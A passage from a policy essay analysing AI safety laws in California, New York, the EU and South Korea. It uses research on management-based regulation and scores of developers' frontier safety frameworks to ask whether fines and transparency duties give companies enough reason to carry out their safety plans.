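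Other schemes have achieved little. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* discusses four studies whose results range from clearly positive to almost no effect. In a voluntary American programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements that companies reported predated the programme. A more successful effort to clean up Boston's Charles River owed much of its effect to inspections and enforcement. Many of the experts whose discussions the paper summarises also doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make very large investments.

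That doubt matters for AI because some safeguards are expensive. A planning exercise may lead a developer to fix a weakness in its monitoring if the fix is cheap, but it is less likely to lead the developer to delay a flagship model for six months while competitors release theirs.

### When a company has reason to carry out its plan

Coglianese and Lazer analyse a company's choice in two steps. The company first decides whether to plan by comparing the cost of planning with the expected benefits and the penalty for not planning. Once it has a plan, it carries out a costly measure only if the measure costs less than the penalty it expects for leaving it out, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

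Results differ widely between the AI laws. The table is for a hypothetical company that cares only about fines and puts its chance of paying the maximum at 10%.

| Law | Maximum fine | Most it would spend on a safeguard to avoid the fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million |
| New York as signed, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
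| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,300) | 3 million won (about $2,030) |

Suppose the outside testing promised by Alder, the imaginary Californian developer, costs $500,000. Alder then saves money by breaking its promise unless it thinks it has at least a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine. Real companies also worry about their reputation, lawsuits, court orders and losing staff. The table therefore understates their reasons to comply, but it shows how much California and South Korea rely on those other pressures.

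A duty to carry out plans can also discourage planning. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The study is worth $100,000, before its cost. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000. The company would then rather not do the study.

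California has a version of this problem, since Birch avoids penalties by promising very little. The usual remedy is to require companies to write good plans as well as follow them, which works only if the regulator can judge the plans. Department of Agriculture inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The department's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. California's disaster agency faces the same difficulty with AI and has no inspectors on site.

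### What developers had promised by the end of 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was in practices that at least one competitor had already promised.

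Among the decision-making criteria, the frameworks did best on how the company decides whether to proceed with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks therefore described who makes the decision without giving a measurable level of risk at which the company must not proceed. Many important commitments also contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation in California.

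These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The test is also demanding for a young industry because it uses nuclear power and aviation as models.

The study does help show where the laws require something new. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies covered by SB 53 "are basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). That is mostly true of publishing a framework, but less true of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires measurable risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, or of South Korea, where a group independent of the development and business teams must assess the risks. In seven of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found little or no provision for staff who could challenge management's decisions.

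SB 53 does address one problem they identified, which is that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The law now makes large developers publish their reasons for material changes. Its main effect may therefore be to make it harder for companies to abandon existing practices quietly. That would be useful but difficult to measure, because companies would simply continue what they already do.

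A company may be able to limit its duties under SB 53 by keeping its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its older safety policy. Using separate documents can also make legal duties clearer.

It is too early to measure how much these laws have changed conduct. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for only four. Frameworks written before then are also poor evidence of the laws' effects, like the improvements the metal finishers made before their programme began.

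### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of transparency can argue that training compute is a weak measure of danger, so a threshold will sometimes cover a harmless model. If the developer only has to file a report, the mistake wastes some staff time, but a ban would keep a useful product from everyone. It therefore makes sense to attach light duties to training compute and save heavier ones for models that tests have shown to be dangerous.

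Publication could also help to develop those tests. Bommasani and colleagues favour rules that generate evidence for later policy. They found that AI companies reveal little about important parts of their work, including safety practices and testing before release. Brookings similarly sees SB 53 as a way to gather information before California decides whether to regulate more strictly.

This argument considers only models that the threshold covers by mistake. When a model is dangerous, publishing a report does not reduce the danger unless somebody acts on it. Doctors use crude screening tests because anyone with a worrying result then gets a better test. In the EU, the Commission can follow up by evaluating a model itself, but California does not require any second step.

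Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more than publication, summarising their approach as "trust but verify" and making outside evaluation one of their main recommendations. As CSIS notes, California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The most useful evidence, the incident reports, is confidential in both states. Brookings itself questions whether the public reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

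Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) takes the opposing view that disclosure is an inadequate response to catastrophic risk. It scores SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate what they can do and let others verify it, while SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent".

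That description is a little unfair, because a large developer can be penalised for not doing what it said it would do. The better reply is that nobody yet knows where to set a fixed limit. A badly chosen one could block harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and companies might focus on passing the test rather than on safety. New York's "unreasonable risk" standard avoided false precision, but it left companies to guess what a court would later decide.

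But rules can be stricter without setting fixed limits. Coglianese and Crum suggest that riskier AI might justify more frequent monitoring, greater disclosure of test results, or even a regulator's approval of the company's plan. Illinois's audits are a modest step in that direction. All of these measures would still be risk management, and they would address much of Stanford's complaint without requiring legislators to decide exactly how safe a model must be.

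The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports both sides. An outside group was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework within six weeks because the framework and the safety report were public, which is how transparency is supposed to work. But the group could not inspect the model or sue OpenAI under SB 53.
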